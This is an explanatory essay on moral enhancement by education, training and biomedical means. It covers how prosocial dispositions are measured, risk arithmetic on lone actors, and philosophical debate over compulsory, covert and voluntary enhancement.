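# Moral enhancement by education, contemplative training and neurotechnology: can it change people at scale, and what would it risk?

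## What moral enhancement is and how moral dispositions are measured

Moral enhancement is the deliberate attempt to make people morally better, by any means. Parents attempt it when they teach a child to share, as do adults who take up meditation hoping to become kinder. Moral bioenhancement is the kind that uses biomedical means, such as drugs, brain stimulation or genetic selection. In *Moral enhancement*, a short overview from the University of Oxford, Forsberg and Douglas count childhood education, introspection and reading literature among the familiar forms, and drugs that reduce aggression or amplify empathy among the biomedical ones. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015), like most of the ethics literature, uses "enhancement" on its own to mean a biomedical intervention, which would exclude a course in compassion.

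The modern debate dates from 2008, when the *Journal of Applied Philosophy* published two papers in the same issue. In *Moral Enhancement*, Douglas (2008) argued that it is sometimes permissible for people to improve their own motives by biomedical means. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that research on making people smarter must be accompanied by research on making them morally better, because scientific progress is making weapons of mass destruction available to ever smaller groups.

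Under Douglas's definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way that one can reasonably expect to give her better motives in future, taken in sum, than she would otherwise have had. The change need not come from a pill. A pill that weakened both her racism and her affection for her children might not qualify, because it might leave her motives no better overall. A course that unexpectedly backfired would still have qualified when she signed up, because the definition depends on reasonable expectation. Douglas deliberately does not claim that the enhanced person has a better character or will behave better.

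### Emotion, motivation, judgement and conduct

Moral improvement could mean better emotions, motivation, judgement or conduct, and a person can have one of these without the others. Suppose an old woman comes home from hospital with a broken hip and cannot do her shopping. One neighbour feels her misery so keenly that he avoids her. Another badly wants to help but wrongly decides that she would find an offer insulting. A third knows he ought to help but doesn't. A fourth brings her groceries every week because he hopes to inherit her money. Only the fourth helps her, but few people would consider him the most moral of the four.

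*The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014), a review of the published arguments, found ethicists divided over whether changing behaviour is enough for moral enhancement or whether moral reasoning, insight and will must change too. A different problem is knowing what is good but failing to do it, which the Greeks called *akrasia*, or weakness of will. John Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, emphasises this gap and holds that ethical expertise covers only knowing the good.

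Followers of the main ethical traditions would choose different targets for moral enhancement. According to the philosopher Mark Rowlands, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a follower of Kant would want to strengthen people's capacity to examine their motives and act on principle, an Aristotelian would cultivate practical wisdom, and a follower of Hume would work on sympathy. The right target also varies from person to person. Douglas observes that more sympathy might improve someone who feels little of it, but would probably not improve someone already overwhelmed by it.

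Douglas avoids the disagreement by looking for "counter-moral emotions", which interfere with good motives on nearly any view of what good motives are. His examples are a strong aversion to certain racial groups and an impulse towards violent aggression. This approach works well for the worst failings but helps much less in saying what an already decent person should become. Forsberg and Douglas leave it unclear how far such proposals apply beyond the worst cases.

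Whatever it targets, moral enhancement lasts only if it changes a person's moral dispositions, which are stable tendencies to feel, judge or act in morally relevant ways across situations. A passing state, such as an hour of generosity after a sad film, is much easier to produce.

### Empathy, empathic distress and compassion

*A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* (Singer, 2025), a review of two decades of work on how the brain handles other people's emotions, uses a definition of empathy with four parts: a person is in an emotional state, the state resembles someone else's, seeing or imagining the other person brought it on, and the person knows that the other is its source. Without that knowledge, the result is emotional contagion, which occurs in young children and many animals.

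Empathic distress occurs when someone shares another person's feelings so intensely that the line between self and other blurs. They feel the other's suffering as their own burden and naturally want to get away from it. Compassion is concern for someone who is suffering and a wish to relieve that suffering, and it does not require feeling the same pain. Singer distinguishes all of these from theory of mind, the purely cognitive ability to work out what others think and feel. In psychopathy, theory of mind is intact but empathy is reduced, so understanding people better does not necessarily lead to treating them better.

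The distinction between empathy and compassion rests partly on a training experiment by Singer's own group. Volunteers watched videos of people suffering before any training, after empathy training, and again after compassion training. A comparison group learned a memory technique instead. Empathy training increased the volunteers' negative feelings, along with activity in the anterior insula and the anterior middle cingulate cortex, two regions involved in the emotional side of one's own pain. After compassion training, negative feelings fell back to their starting level, positive feelings rose, and activity increased in areas associated with reward and affiliation. Because the volunteers took compassion training second, the experiment cannot show how it would affect people whom empathy training had not just upset. It also measured feelings and brain activity, not whether the volunteers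 became more likely to help others.

Still, the difference matters in practice. Singer argues that the "compassion fatigue" of nurses and other carers would be better called "empathic distress fatigue". On this account, a drug that only amplified empathy might make more people turn away from those who are suffering.

### How researchers measure moral dispositions

Researchers cannot observe a disposition directly, so they infer it from what people say about themselves and what they do in tasks where being generous means giving something up. In *The Structure of Human Prosociality*, Böckler, Tusche and Singer (2016) assessed 329 adults on fourteen measures of prosocial behaviour, meaning action that benefits others and requires some sacrifice from the person who acts.

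| Measure | What the participant does | What counts as the score |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | Divides money with an anonymous stranger, who has no say | Share given away |
| Trust game | Sends money to a stranger, who receives three times the amount | Share sent |
| Punishment games | Pays to take money from someone who divided a sum unfairly | Share spent on punishing |
| Donation task | Reads about real charities and decides how much to give | Average donation |
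| Staged helping (the Zurich Prosocial Game) | Steers a figure through a maze and can use up scarce keys to clear another player's path | How often the participant helps |
| Hypothetical choices | Divides imaginary money with friends, acquaintances and strangers | How generous the choices are |
| Questionnaires | Rates statements about their own helpfulness, concern for others or cynicism | Total or average rating |

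The stakes in the games were real but small. In the dictator game, participants had between 6 and 14 euros to divide and gave away about a third of it. They believed they were playing with other people, but a computer simulated the other players, and the researchers told them so only after the study.

Böckler and colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups measures whose scores rise and fall together. They found four groups, one of which was strategic giving, like the fourth neighbour's. That group needed further confirmation, and *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour* (Böckler, Tusche and colleagues, 2018) used the other three. Altruistically motivated behaviour covers giving, trusting, donating, helping and the hypothetical choices. Norm motivated behaviour is the willingness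 to pay to punish unfairness. Self-reported prosociality covers the questionnaire scores.

The three factors were almost uncorrelated. No correlation between them exceeded 0.07 at any point over nine months, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People who described themselves as kind were no more likely than others to give money away in the tasks. In the 2016 study, women rated themselves as more prosocial than men did but behaved less altruistically.

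The factors also differ in stability. Among participants who received no training, the correlation between scores at the start and nine months later was 0.80 for self-reports, 0.48 for altruistic behaviour and 0.27 for norm motivated behaviour. Self-reports are therefore the most stable of these measures, but not necessarily the most informative.

Critics have pointed to statistically impossible values in the 2016 analysis, such as negative variances, which usually mean that a model fits its data badly. The split between generosity and punishment looks more reliable, because a separate analysis of twelve economic measures in *Caring Cooperators and Powerful Punishers* produced much the same division.

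Self-reports may match behaviour more closely than the model implies. Binder, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing three altruism facets by economic games and self-report*, used a questionnaire mostly about what people do, such as helping without expecting a return, whereas older scales focus more on feelings and attitudes. Scores for help-giving correlated modestly, at 0.27, with the amount shared in the dictator game, which means the two measures have about 7 per cent of their variation in common (the square of the correlation). Self-reported readiness to punish hardly predicted punishment in the games. A rise in questionnaire scores after a course is therefore weak evidence that anyone behaves differently.

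### Effect sizes and control groups

Different measures use different units, so researchers express results as effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individuals vary. In the larger of the two samples from 2016, participants in the dictator game gave away an average of about 32 per cent of their money, with an SD of about 18 percentage points. An effect of 0.3 SD would raise the average gift to a little over 37 per cent, which is roughly 50 cents more out of ten euros.

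Suppose the scores of 1,000 untrained and 1,000 trained people form two bell curves of equal width, with the trained average 0.3 SD higher. The curves overlap by 88 per cent, and 618 of the trained people score above the untrained average, compared with 500 of the untrained. A randomly chosen trained person outscores a randomly chosen untrained person 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the course had no effect, so an observer who met people from both groups would struggle to tell who had taken it.

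The numbers change proportionally more at the extremes. About 23 per 1,000 untrained people score more than two SD above the untrained average, compared with 45 per 1,000 trained people. About 23 untrained and 11 trained people per 1,000 score more than two SD below it. A small average effect could therefore still matter across a whole country. However, these figures assume normally distributed scores, and dictator-game data are skewed, with many people giving nothing. An average gain of 0.3 SD could also mean either that everyone changed slightly or that a third of the group moved by 0.9 SD and the rest didn't change.

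Interpreting an effect size requires knowing the comparison group. Böckler and colleagues reported in 2018 that altruistic behaviour rose by 0.30 SD after compassion training, relative to people who took the tests but received no training. This comparison is useful because repeating a test changes how people respond to it. Spending on punishment, for example, declined over the months in both trained and untrained participants. But the comparison cannot separate the effect of a course's content from the effects of weekly company, the teacher's attention and the hope that the course will work.

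For that, researchers need an active control, a group that does something different for the same length of time. The empathy experiment used training in a memory technique. Singer says the ReSource project, the nine-month trial behind the 2018 paper, used its compassion and perspective-taking modules as controls for each other. By contrast, the Shamatha Project, an early study of 60 experienced meditators on a three-month retreat, compared them only with similar people on a waiting list. Even a good active control has limits, because people on a compassion course can guess that the researchers hope to see generosity, while people in a memory class get no such hint.

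### Three tests for change at scale

An intervention that works in a well-controlled laboratory study can be said to change people at scale only if its effect also lasts, carries over to ordinary life and holds up when the intervention is delivered to large numbers of people.

A change is lasting if it is still there months or years later, preferably after people have stopped practising. Measurements at the end of a course cannot show this. A single game is also weak evidence of whether a particular person has kept a gain, since Binder and colleagues cite a retest correlation of only 0.36 over about four months. Averages across large groups or several tasks are more reliable.

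Economic games are a weak test of whether a moral change carries over to ordinary life. *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019) compared people's choices in games with their social behaviour in the field and their reported past behaviour. The games explained both poorly. Across the earlier studies that the paper pooled, the average correlation between laboratory and field behaviour was 0.14. Someone who becomes more generous in the dictator game may well become a better neighbour, but the game alone gives little reason to expect it.

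Mass delivery removes much of what makes a trial work. The ReSource team screened its applicants extensively, admitted only people aged 20 to 55, and opened each three-month module with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly two-hour sessions with a teacher and daily practice. No government could offer that to everyone. Apps are far cheaper, and Singer's group has tested ten-week app-based programmes, but Singer also warns against promises of results from a few minutes of app-based meditation or a weekend course. Some changes in body awareness took six to nine months of daily practice to appear. Dropout reduces the average effect further. If a course raises altruistic behaviour by 0.3 SD in those who finish it, but only one person in three finishes and the rest gain nothing, the average gain across the population is 0.1 SD. About 54 people in 100 would then score above the old average, compared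 with 62 if everyone finished.

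## The case for compulsory moral enhancement

A small average rise in generosity is little comfort to anyone who fears the few people willing to start a plague. Persson and Savulescu had those people in mind in 2008, when they concluded that moral bioenhancement should be compulsory if anyone ever made it safe. They developed the argument over that paper, several replies to critics and the book *Unfit for the Future* (2012). It has six steps:

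1. Human moral psychology evolved in small groups and suits them better than it suits a global society.
2. Causing great harm is easier than doing an equal amount of good.
3. Technology is giving more and more people the power to cause a catastrophe.
4. Liberal democracies will not fix this, because voters neglect distant people and the future.
5. Traditional moral education is probably too weak and too slow to remove the danger in time.
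6. Researchers should therefore look for biomedical means, and governments should make safe and effective ones compulsory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to volunteer.

### From small groups to ultimate harm

Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, present the first step as a hypothesis based on evolutionary biology and psychology. For nearly all of human history, people lived in societies small enough for everyone to know everyone else, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings and the near future. This would explain why someone who would gladly shop for a neighbour with a broken hip may feel almost nothing about a famine abroad. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on the evolutionary explanation, only on the claim that people care much less about strangers and later generations.

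"Ultimate harm" is Persson and Savulescu's term for making worthwhile life on Earth forever impossible. Around the middle of the twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to cause it. Persson and Savulescu expect "many more people, perhaps millions" to gain similar power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, artificial intelligence or cyberterrorism. The case for compulsion depends heavily on this forecast. Even if only a tiny fraction of people would ever use such power, a population of billions is bound to include some who would.

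Ultimate harm could also come about without anyone intending it. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, distinguishes weapons, which people build to destroy, from dangers such as climate change and antibiotic resistance, which grow because people will not change their habits. The fourth step mainly concerns dangers of this second kind. Andersson, in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, quotes Persson and Savulescu's view that liberal democracy cannot overcome the deficiencies of human moral psychology. A politician who asks for sacrifices on behalf of foreigners or future generations needs votes from people who care mostly about their families, their friends and the next few years.

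These two dangers support different policies. Greenhouse gas emissions add up across people, so if 90 per cent of equally polluting people halved theirs while the rest carried on as before, the total would fall by 45 per cent. But a single refuser with an engineered virus could kill everyone. The failings of voters are therefore a reason to improve as many people as possible, but only the danger from lone actors gives a strong reason to compel the few who refuse.

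Persson and Savulescu call traditional methods of moral education "probably insufficient" and want to add biomedical means. Their urgency comes from the third step, since the dangerous technologies are already spreading.

### Is it easier to harm than to help?

Harris, their most persistent critic, called the second step "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu give the everyday example that most drivers in a city could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Harris replied with the case of a man who stopped a terrorist attack, saving a great many lives at once. Persson and Savulescu don't deny that this happens, but they argue that a rescuer must first find people in danger and be in a position to help, whereas a killer can choose the time and place.

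Charitable giving is a harder case for them. By their own figure, most people in rich countries could save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by donating to the most cost-effective aid agencies. They answer that donors cannot claim all the credit, because other people built the agencies. They add that a fair comparison would imagine equally efficient "harm agencies" selling cheap ways to kill. But a bioterrorist also relies on other people's work, including decades of published research. And the actual risk depends on existing institutions, which make it cheaper to help people and harder to kill them.

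Harris also pointed to vaccines, which can save as many people as a disease would have killed. Persson and Savulescu reply that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year World Health Organization programme, with work in every country, however badly governed. Someone could cause a global epidemic much faster by releasing a modified virus in the world's major airports. Even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, an attacker could use a different weapon.

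They also argue more generally that it is easier to harm than to benefit, and compare a life to a house of cards. Removing one card brings the house down, but keeping it up requires all or most of the cards to stay in place. Killing a person takes away her whole future, while saving her once secures only one of the countless things she needs to have one. The same holds for humanity. Harris objected that a good person could save the world as quickly as a madman could destroy it, by killing the madman at his doomsday machine. But that rescue would not stop the next madman or an asteroid, so no act of "ultimate benefit" matches ultimate harm.

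This version of the second step is convincing, and it is all the argument requires. But it also creates a problem for the remedy, because a worldwide programme of compulsory enhancement would itself be fragile. It would have to work in every country and every generation, and a few failures could defeat it.

### The arithmetic of lone actors

Nobody knows how many people could cause ultimate harm or how likely each is to do it, but invented numbers can illustrate the argument. Suppose N people could cause such harm, and each has the same independent chance p of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^N, so the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If N is one million and p is one in 100 million, the yearly risk is about 1 per cent. Over a century, the exponent becomes 100N and the risk rises to 63 per cent.

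Now suppose that enhancement makes anyone who receives it completely harmless. If the people who refuse it are a random sample of the million, enhancing 90 per cent of people cuts the number of possible attackers to 100,000, and enhancing 99 per cent cuts it to 10,000. The risk falls almost in proportion to the number of possible attackers.

But the danger is probably not spread so evenly. Suppose 1,000 of the million account for all of it, each with a yearly chance of one in 100,000. The total risk is the same as before, but the effect of refusals now depends heavily on who refuses.

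| Share of capable people enhanced | Risk over a century if refusers are random | If half of the dangerous 1,000 refuse | If all of the dangerous 1,000 refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 39% | 63% |
| 99% | 1.0% | 39% | 63% |

In the last column, enhancing 990,000 people achieves nothing. This is the best case for compulsion, and it assumes that dangerous people are much more likely to refuse. That is plausible for someone planning mass murder, but less obvious for a careless scientist, who might volunteer gladly and whose mistakes could be just as deadly. Harris raised incompetence as an objection, and Persson and Savulescu agreed that it is also a danger. They claim only that moral enhancement is necessary for safety, not sufficient.

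The Prindle Institute's *Too Clever for Our Own Good?*, a popular essay on the debate, compares leaving anyone unenhanced to Russian roulette, in which even the slightest chance of death is too high. The comparison makes the choice look all-or-nothing, but reducing the risk from 63 per cent to 1 per cent would be an enormous achievement.

A legal obligation also would not ensure that everyone was enhanced. If 99.9 per cent of people complied, the 1,000 evaders could be the people the law was meant to reach. Coverage would also have to be global. If a country had a fifth of the capable people and enhanced them all, the risk over a century would fall only from 63 to 55 per cent. The Prindle essay considers agreement among all the world's governments practically impossible, given how they have handled climate change.

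The strength of the treatment matters as much as its reach. If it only halved each person's chance of causing a catastrophe, enhancing everyone would leave a risk of 39 per cent, the same as if half of the dangerous people refused a perfect treatment. The spread of technology could also cancel the gains. If the number of people capable of causing a catastrophe rose from one million to ten million, with danger spread evenly among them, enhancing 90 per cent of them at random would only bring the risk back to 63 per cent.

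A weak treatment might still reduce the number of very dangerous people. Suppose that the dangerous 1,000 are the lowest 0.1 per cent on a bell curve of moral disposition. Raising everyone by 0.3 SD would leave about 350 people below the original cutoff, and the risk over a century would fall to about 30 per cent. But this assumes that the treatment works as well on would-be mass murderers as on everyone else, which no study of volunteers could establish.

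If the danger is so concentrated, a government might prefer to compel only the dangerous. According to *Biomedical moral enhancement for psychopaths*, some ethicists would force treatment on psychopaths alone, partly because the law already punishes them. But psychopathy is at best a rough guide to who would end the world, and any screening test for such a rare trait would make many mistakes. Suppose a test identified 90 per cent of the dangerous 1,000 and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 50,850 people, more than 98 per cent of them harmless, and miss 100 dangerous ones. Treating everyone flagged would reduce the risk over a century to 9.5 per cent. This would wrong many people, but far fewer than forcing treatment on the whole million.

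### Scientific progress and the missing treatment

Persson and Savulescu need science to produce moral enhancement, but they also see it as the source of the danger. In a 2010 reply, Elizabeth Fenton objected that they overstated the risks of making people smarter and underestimated the benefits, since better science might save humanity. Harris similarly accused them of betting against scientific progress and wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold.

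Persson and Savulescu answer that they had called progress worse only "in one respect". They later went further, suggesting that technological development has been for the worse, all things considered, ever since science provided the means of ultimate harm, and that this holds for as long as people cannot handle those means responsibly. They still do not want to stop it, because they see almost no chance of undoing humanity's destructive power and think moral enhancement is so urgent that it would be incoherent to delay research that might produce it. They would rather have both kinds of enhancement and direct some research towards the moral kind. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but their argument does not show that moral enhancement would arrive first.

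No such treatment exists yet. In their 2012 book, Persson and Savulescu conceded that biomedical means of moral enhancement with sufficiently precise effects had not been discovered and "perhaps they never will be". They also noted that the field was tiny and only a few years old. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of experiments, casts more doubt on the idea of one treatment for everybody. Brain stimulation affects particular capacities, which influence some moral behaviour, and not always for the better. More empathy, for instance, might make people kinder to their own group and harsher in retaliating against outsiders. Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen both altruism and the sense of justice. A stronger sense of justice might restrain such favouritism, but this would require a treatment that improved both together.

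Andersson argues that compulsory moral enhancement defeats itself. If people are as morally deficient as Persson and Savulescu believe, deficient people will design and supervise the programme. One reader replied that the premise is milder. People may usually make good moral decisions but occasionally fail catastrophically, in which case their ordinary judgement could be good enough to set up a programme. The same objection would also rule out moral education, since imperfect parents and teachers provide it.

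Critics also dispute whether ultimate harm is the worst possible outcome. According to Gibson, the philosopher Vojin Rakić holds that compulsion would take away a freedom so central to being human that losing it would itself be a form of ultimate harm.

### How firmly do they hold to compulsion?

The 2008 paper argued that if researchers ever developed safe moral enhancements, there would be strong reasons to think that their use "should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water". Education differs from fluoride because schools teach openly and pupils can reject what they hear, whereas fluoride works on everyone who drinks the water, whatever they think of it.

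Gibson reports that Persson and Savulescu defended compulsion against Rakić in 2013 but moved away from it in later work. Gibson also questions whether compulsion is needed, because wide voluntary uptake might restrain even the unenhanced. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, a 2016 reply to Harris, Persson and Savulescu emphasised that effective enhancement presupposes moral reasoning. They also defended the God Machine, an imaginary computer that blocks only atrocious decisions.

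Their account of what enhancement would do also seems to have shifted. Harris (2016) points out in *Moral Blindness* that they had come to distinguish between improving people's morality and making people more motivated to be moral, a distinction the 2008 paper had not highlighted. This distinction matters a great deal to the argument about lone actors. Greater motivation could help someone who knows that releasing a virus is wrong but is tempted anyway. It would do nothing to stop a fanatic who believes that mass murder is his duty, and it might make people with bad beliefs worse, as Andersson suggests in the discussion below his essay.

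### Should compulsory enhancement be secret?

Anyone determined to cause a catastrophe would also be determined to avoid moral bioenhancement. Crutchfield (2018), in *Compulsory moral bioenhancement should be covert*, argues that if it ought to be compulsory, governments or other administrators ought to give it to people without their knowledge. Crutchfield assumes that moral bioenhancement is safe, effective and necessary to prevent ultimate harm, and does not try to prove that it should be compulsory.

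The first step is to treat the programme as public health, because it aims to protect whole populations. Public health ethics allows restrictions that would be wrong in ordinary medicine. For example, a doctor may quarantine a patient with a dangerous infection, but not one with an equally serious disease that isn't contagious.

Crutchfield then compares two programmes that give children the enhancement at the age of their routine vaccinations. In the open one, parents know about it and it appears in the child's health records. In the secret one, children receive it with their ordinary vaccines, it appears in no record, and only a few people know it exists. The enhancement could reach other people through the public water supply or the ventilation of public buildings.

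Crutchfield argues that a secret programme would serve several values better than an open one. It would reach more people, so it would be more likely to prevent ultimate harm, and it would spare objectors the distress of knowing what had happened to them. It would not require fining or imprisoning people who refuse. It would also treat everyone alike, since the rich could not pay a fine to opt out and sceptical doctors could not quietly skip it. He even claims it would be better for autonomy, because people can more easily accept their new motives as their own if they don't know where they came from.

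Crutchfield concedes that the open programme is better for transparency and probably for trust and solidarity, and that discovering the secret one could destabilise a society. But ultimate harm would destabilise it too. He offers no rule for ranking these values, but argues that utility, liberty, equality and fairness have been more central to moral and political philosophy, so anyone who puts transparency and trust first has to justify that ranking.

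Both versions would work no faster than schooling if only children could be treated. Suppose children receive the enhancement at age five and only people aged 20 to 60 can cause a catastrophe. The first enhanced people would join that group after 15 years, and the last unenhanced people would leave it after about 55. Only treating adults, for instance through the water supply, would avoid the delay that counts against education.

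Zambrano (2019), in *Covert moral bioenhancement, public health, and autonomy*, doubts that the norms of public health should govern such a programme. Savić (2025), in *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, uses a similar case to test Jonny Anomaly's definition of public health. Savić imagines officials adding a compound to the water supply that safely reduces hostility towards other social groups. The compound resembles oxytocin, a hormone that some researchers have linked to trust and empathy. The programme would count as public health under Anomaly's definition because it would use a medicine to produce a benefit open to everyone. Yet Anomaly classes work against racism and violence as social welfare. Savić does not recommend the programme, but his example shows that using a medicine doesn't settle whether a programme belongs to public health.

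*Should Moral Bioenhancement Be Covert?* (Austin-Eames, 2023) sets this question aside because liberty, trust and the rest matter whatever the programme is called. Crutchfield weighs the loss of trust against the harm of a catastrophe, but the relevant comparison is with the extra risk of a catastrophe that openness would bring. Austin-Eames imagines a government that had disguised Covid vaccines as flu vaccines. Only about 3 per cent of people in the UK had refused the Covid vaccine by summer 2021, so the gain would probably not have justified the deception.

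This analogy holds if the people who refuse are a random sample of the population. By the arithmetic above, if 3 per cent of people refused moral enhancement at random, the risk over a century would be about 3 per cent, and there would be little to gain from secrecy. If the refusers included all of the dangerous 1,000, the risk would still be 63 per cent. People who refused the Covid vaccine were not, on the whole, trying to spread the disease, so they are a poor guide to how would-be attackers would behave. Austin-Eames is right that nobody has estimated the extra risk, so nobody can yet claim that it justifies the secrecy.

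The secret would also be hard to keep because many people and organisations would have to cooperate. After a leak, the public might suspect every vaccine of containing something else. In a 2021 book, Crutchfield cited evidence that openness about government decisions does not always increase trust, and that many people are happy for officials to decide in private as long as they can examine the decisions when they want to. Austin-Eames replies that nobody could examine a programme they had never heard of.

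Secrecy also conflicts with publicity, the idea that a government should be able to defend its policies openly to the people who live under them. Two of the public health frameworks Crutchfield draws on include such a requirement, one for transparency and the other for public justification. The missing health records would also make the treatment more dangerous. If it caused a rare illness years later, doctors couldn't link the illness to the treatment, so the programme would undermine the assumption of safety on which the argument rests.

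The dispute about autonomy concerns what people could do if they knew about the enhancement. Zambrano argues that people in an open programme could recognise their new values as products of the treatment and reject them. According to Austin-Eames, Crutchfield replied in *It is better to be ignorant of our moral enhancement* (2019) that a treatment people could simply reject would not work. Austin-Eames doubts that anyone can discard a deep moral commitment at will, but sees a different advantage in an open programme, since people can refuse the treatment and accept the penalty. People in a secret programme do not have that choice, and being unaware of the restriction does not make them any freer than people in an open one.

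Crutchfield accepts that the argument "cuts both ways". Someone convinced that compulsion is necessary may conclude that secrecy is justified, but someone who finds secrecy intolerable may conclude that enhancement should be voluntary or not happen at all. He doubts that a voluntary programme could prevent ultimate harm, because the people to worry about have no interest in becoming better.

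## The case for voluntary moral enhancement

People might be entitled to enhance themselves even if Crutchfield is right that a voluntary programme could not prevent a catastrophe. Douglas defended that entitlement in his 2008 paper against what he called the Bioconservative Thesis, which holds that biomedical enhancement would be wrong even if it were possible and legal.

Many arguments for that thesis appeal to harm to other people. For example, someone who makes herself cleverer might take a job from someone who did not. This objection has little force against someone who makes herself less hostile, because the people around her will usually benefit. Douglas therefore offers moral enhancement as a counterexample to the thesis.

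### A pill for bad motives

Douglas bases his argument on counter-moral emotions, such as racial aversion and impulsive aggression, which are usually bad motives and also obstruct good ones. A manager with an aversion to a racial group may treat a candidate from that group unfairly even while trying hard to be fair. But aggression is sometimes useful, for instance when a passer-by has to stop an assault. Douglas therefore claims only that weakening some of these emotions would improve some people in some circumstances.

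Douglas then imagines a man called Smith, who can take a pill that weakens such an emotion. Smith will have some motives that are actually bad unless he takes it, and he can expect better ones if he does. The pill has no side effects, and Smith decides freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas compares him with Jones, who has the same faults but can overcome them by reflection and effort. Almost everyone would agree that Jones has a reason to try. Her reason seems to be that she would have better motives and treat other people better, and the same is true of Smith if he takes the pill.

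Some followers of Kant would reply that only the will can be morally good or bad, so changing an emotion cannot improve anyone's motives. Douglas answers that emotions can corrupt reasoning, so weakening one may help a person to reason well. Another Kantian objection is that new motives are only as good as the motives that led someone to acquire them. Douglas responds with the example of a neo-Nazi who goes to an anti-Semitic rally, is sickened by his companions and comes away with much less hatred of Jews. His motives have improved, even though he went for racist reasons.

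### Do the usual objections apply?

The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that people who seek enhancement are too unwilling to accept what they have been given. Douglas replies that Smith should refuse to accept his bad motives.

Other critics object to the pill itself. Self-education might be a better route, but this counts against the pill only if taking it would make Smith try less hard in other ways, and it might make him try harder. Some critics may complain that pills are unnatural, so Douglas considers what "unnatural" could mean. A pill isn't supernatural, since scientists can study it. It may be unusual, but that alone is no reason to avoid it. It is artificial, but so is a course of self-education. Counting only technology as unnatural would condemn ordinary medicine, and anyone who makes an exception for treating disease has to explain why treating disease is different.

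Smith might also lose something central to his personality. Douglas thinks people have reason to preserve such traits only if the traits have some value, and a violent temper may have none. He also denies that the pill would make Smith less free, since it would remove an obstacle to acting well.

The most interesting objection is that good people invite exploitation. Jack and Jim fish in the same bay and agree to limit their catch. Neither can see the other's catch, but Jim, who is purely self-interested, can tell whether Jack is someone who keeps agreements. In a second bay, Sally and the equally selfish Sam make the same agreement, but Sam values future fish stocks slightly differently than Jim does. The numbers show how good each outcome is for Jim or Sam.

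| What the other person does | Jim keeps to the limit | Jim overfishes | Sam keeps to the limit | Sam overfishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfishes | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Keeps to the limit | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 |

Jim does better by keeping to the limit if Jack is dishonest (5 against 1), but by cheating if Jack becomes honest (11 against 10). Sam, by contrast, cheats a dishonest Sally and cooperates with an honest one. Douglas concludes that Smith's enhancement would probably not increase free-riding overall. His examples show that the effect could go either way, but not which kind of situation is more common. Jim also has to know whether Jack is honest, so the danger would grow if people could easily find out who had been enhanced.

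Douglas concludes only that people sufficiently like Smith could permissibly enhance themselves. He does not argue that they ought to. He also leaves open whether anyone should develop the technology or governments should allow it, because other people might use it to make themselves or others more selfish.

Harris objected in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that prejudice is partly a matter of belief, and that education and public disapproval have already reduced racism dramatically. This limits what the pill could do, because a man who believes that some group is inferior might lose his revulsion but keep his belief, and go on refusing to hire its members. But that limit does not show that Smith would be wrong to take the pill. Douglas (2011) replied in *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* that Harris's concerns show at most that such enhancement is sometimes impermissible.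 He conceded that further argument could make one of them more troubling, namely that people might change their emotions in ways that made them morally worse.

### Which improvements could everyone accept?

Smith's case is easy because nobody defends his bad motives. For harder cases, the philosopher David DeGrazia proposes limiting public policy to improvements that all reasonable moral views would accept. He counts socialists, libertarians and moral conservatives as reasonable, but not neo-Nazis or defenders of apartheid. He admits it is hard to define "reasonable" without assuming the answer. State schools face the same problem and handle it similarly, by teaching civility and leaving more disputed values to parents.

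DeGrazia lists eleven defects that he thinks every reasonable person would recognise. They include:

- antisocial personality disorder and sadism
- the cynicism that leads people to cheat on their taxes
- poor empathy and serious prejudice against outsiders
- weakness of will and impulsive violence
- refusing to compromise when everyone loses by it
- being unable to think about unpleasant facts, such as starving children

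Governments could fund research into treatments for these defects, and could encourage or perhaps require their use if they proved safe and effective. Adults could choose further enhancements for themselves, and parents could choose them for their children. For example, a progressive might choose to have more compassion for the poor, while a conservative might choose a stronger sense of personal responsibility.

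DeGrazia's list works less well for traits that are good in moderation. Many conservatives value loyalty to one's own community, and most people admire loyalty in a friend. But it can come from the same tendency to care more about one's own group as prejudice against outsiders, which is on the list. Reasonable people agree that an official who denies medical care to foreigners is wrong, but they disagree about a woman who gives all her charitable donations to her home town. A drug that weakened the tendency to favor one's own group would affect both.

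Anger at injustice raises the same difficulty. The list counts refusing to compromise as a defect only when everyone loses. An abolitionist who would not bargain with slaveholders does not fit that description, because the slaveholders gained from slavery. But a drug's effects cannot be limited in the same way. If it reduced anger in general, it might calm both the man who hits his neighbour and the woman who organises a strike. Agreement about defects is therefore not enough to justify a treatment, because reasonable people would also have to agree about all its other effects.

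DeGrazia's list includes the failure to grasp complicated moral facts, and his example is how rich people benefit from the legacy of colonialism. Some of the libertarians he considers reasonable would dispute that example.

### Genetic virtue and ordinary upbringing

In *Genetic Virtue*, the philosopher Mark Walker (2003) proposed starting moral enhancement before birth, through what became known as the Genetic Virtue Project. Ethicists would describe how truthful, just and caring people behave, psychologists would measure how far these traits are inherited, and geneticists would look for the genes involved. Parents could then select embryos with promising genes, or doctors could edit an embryo's genes.

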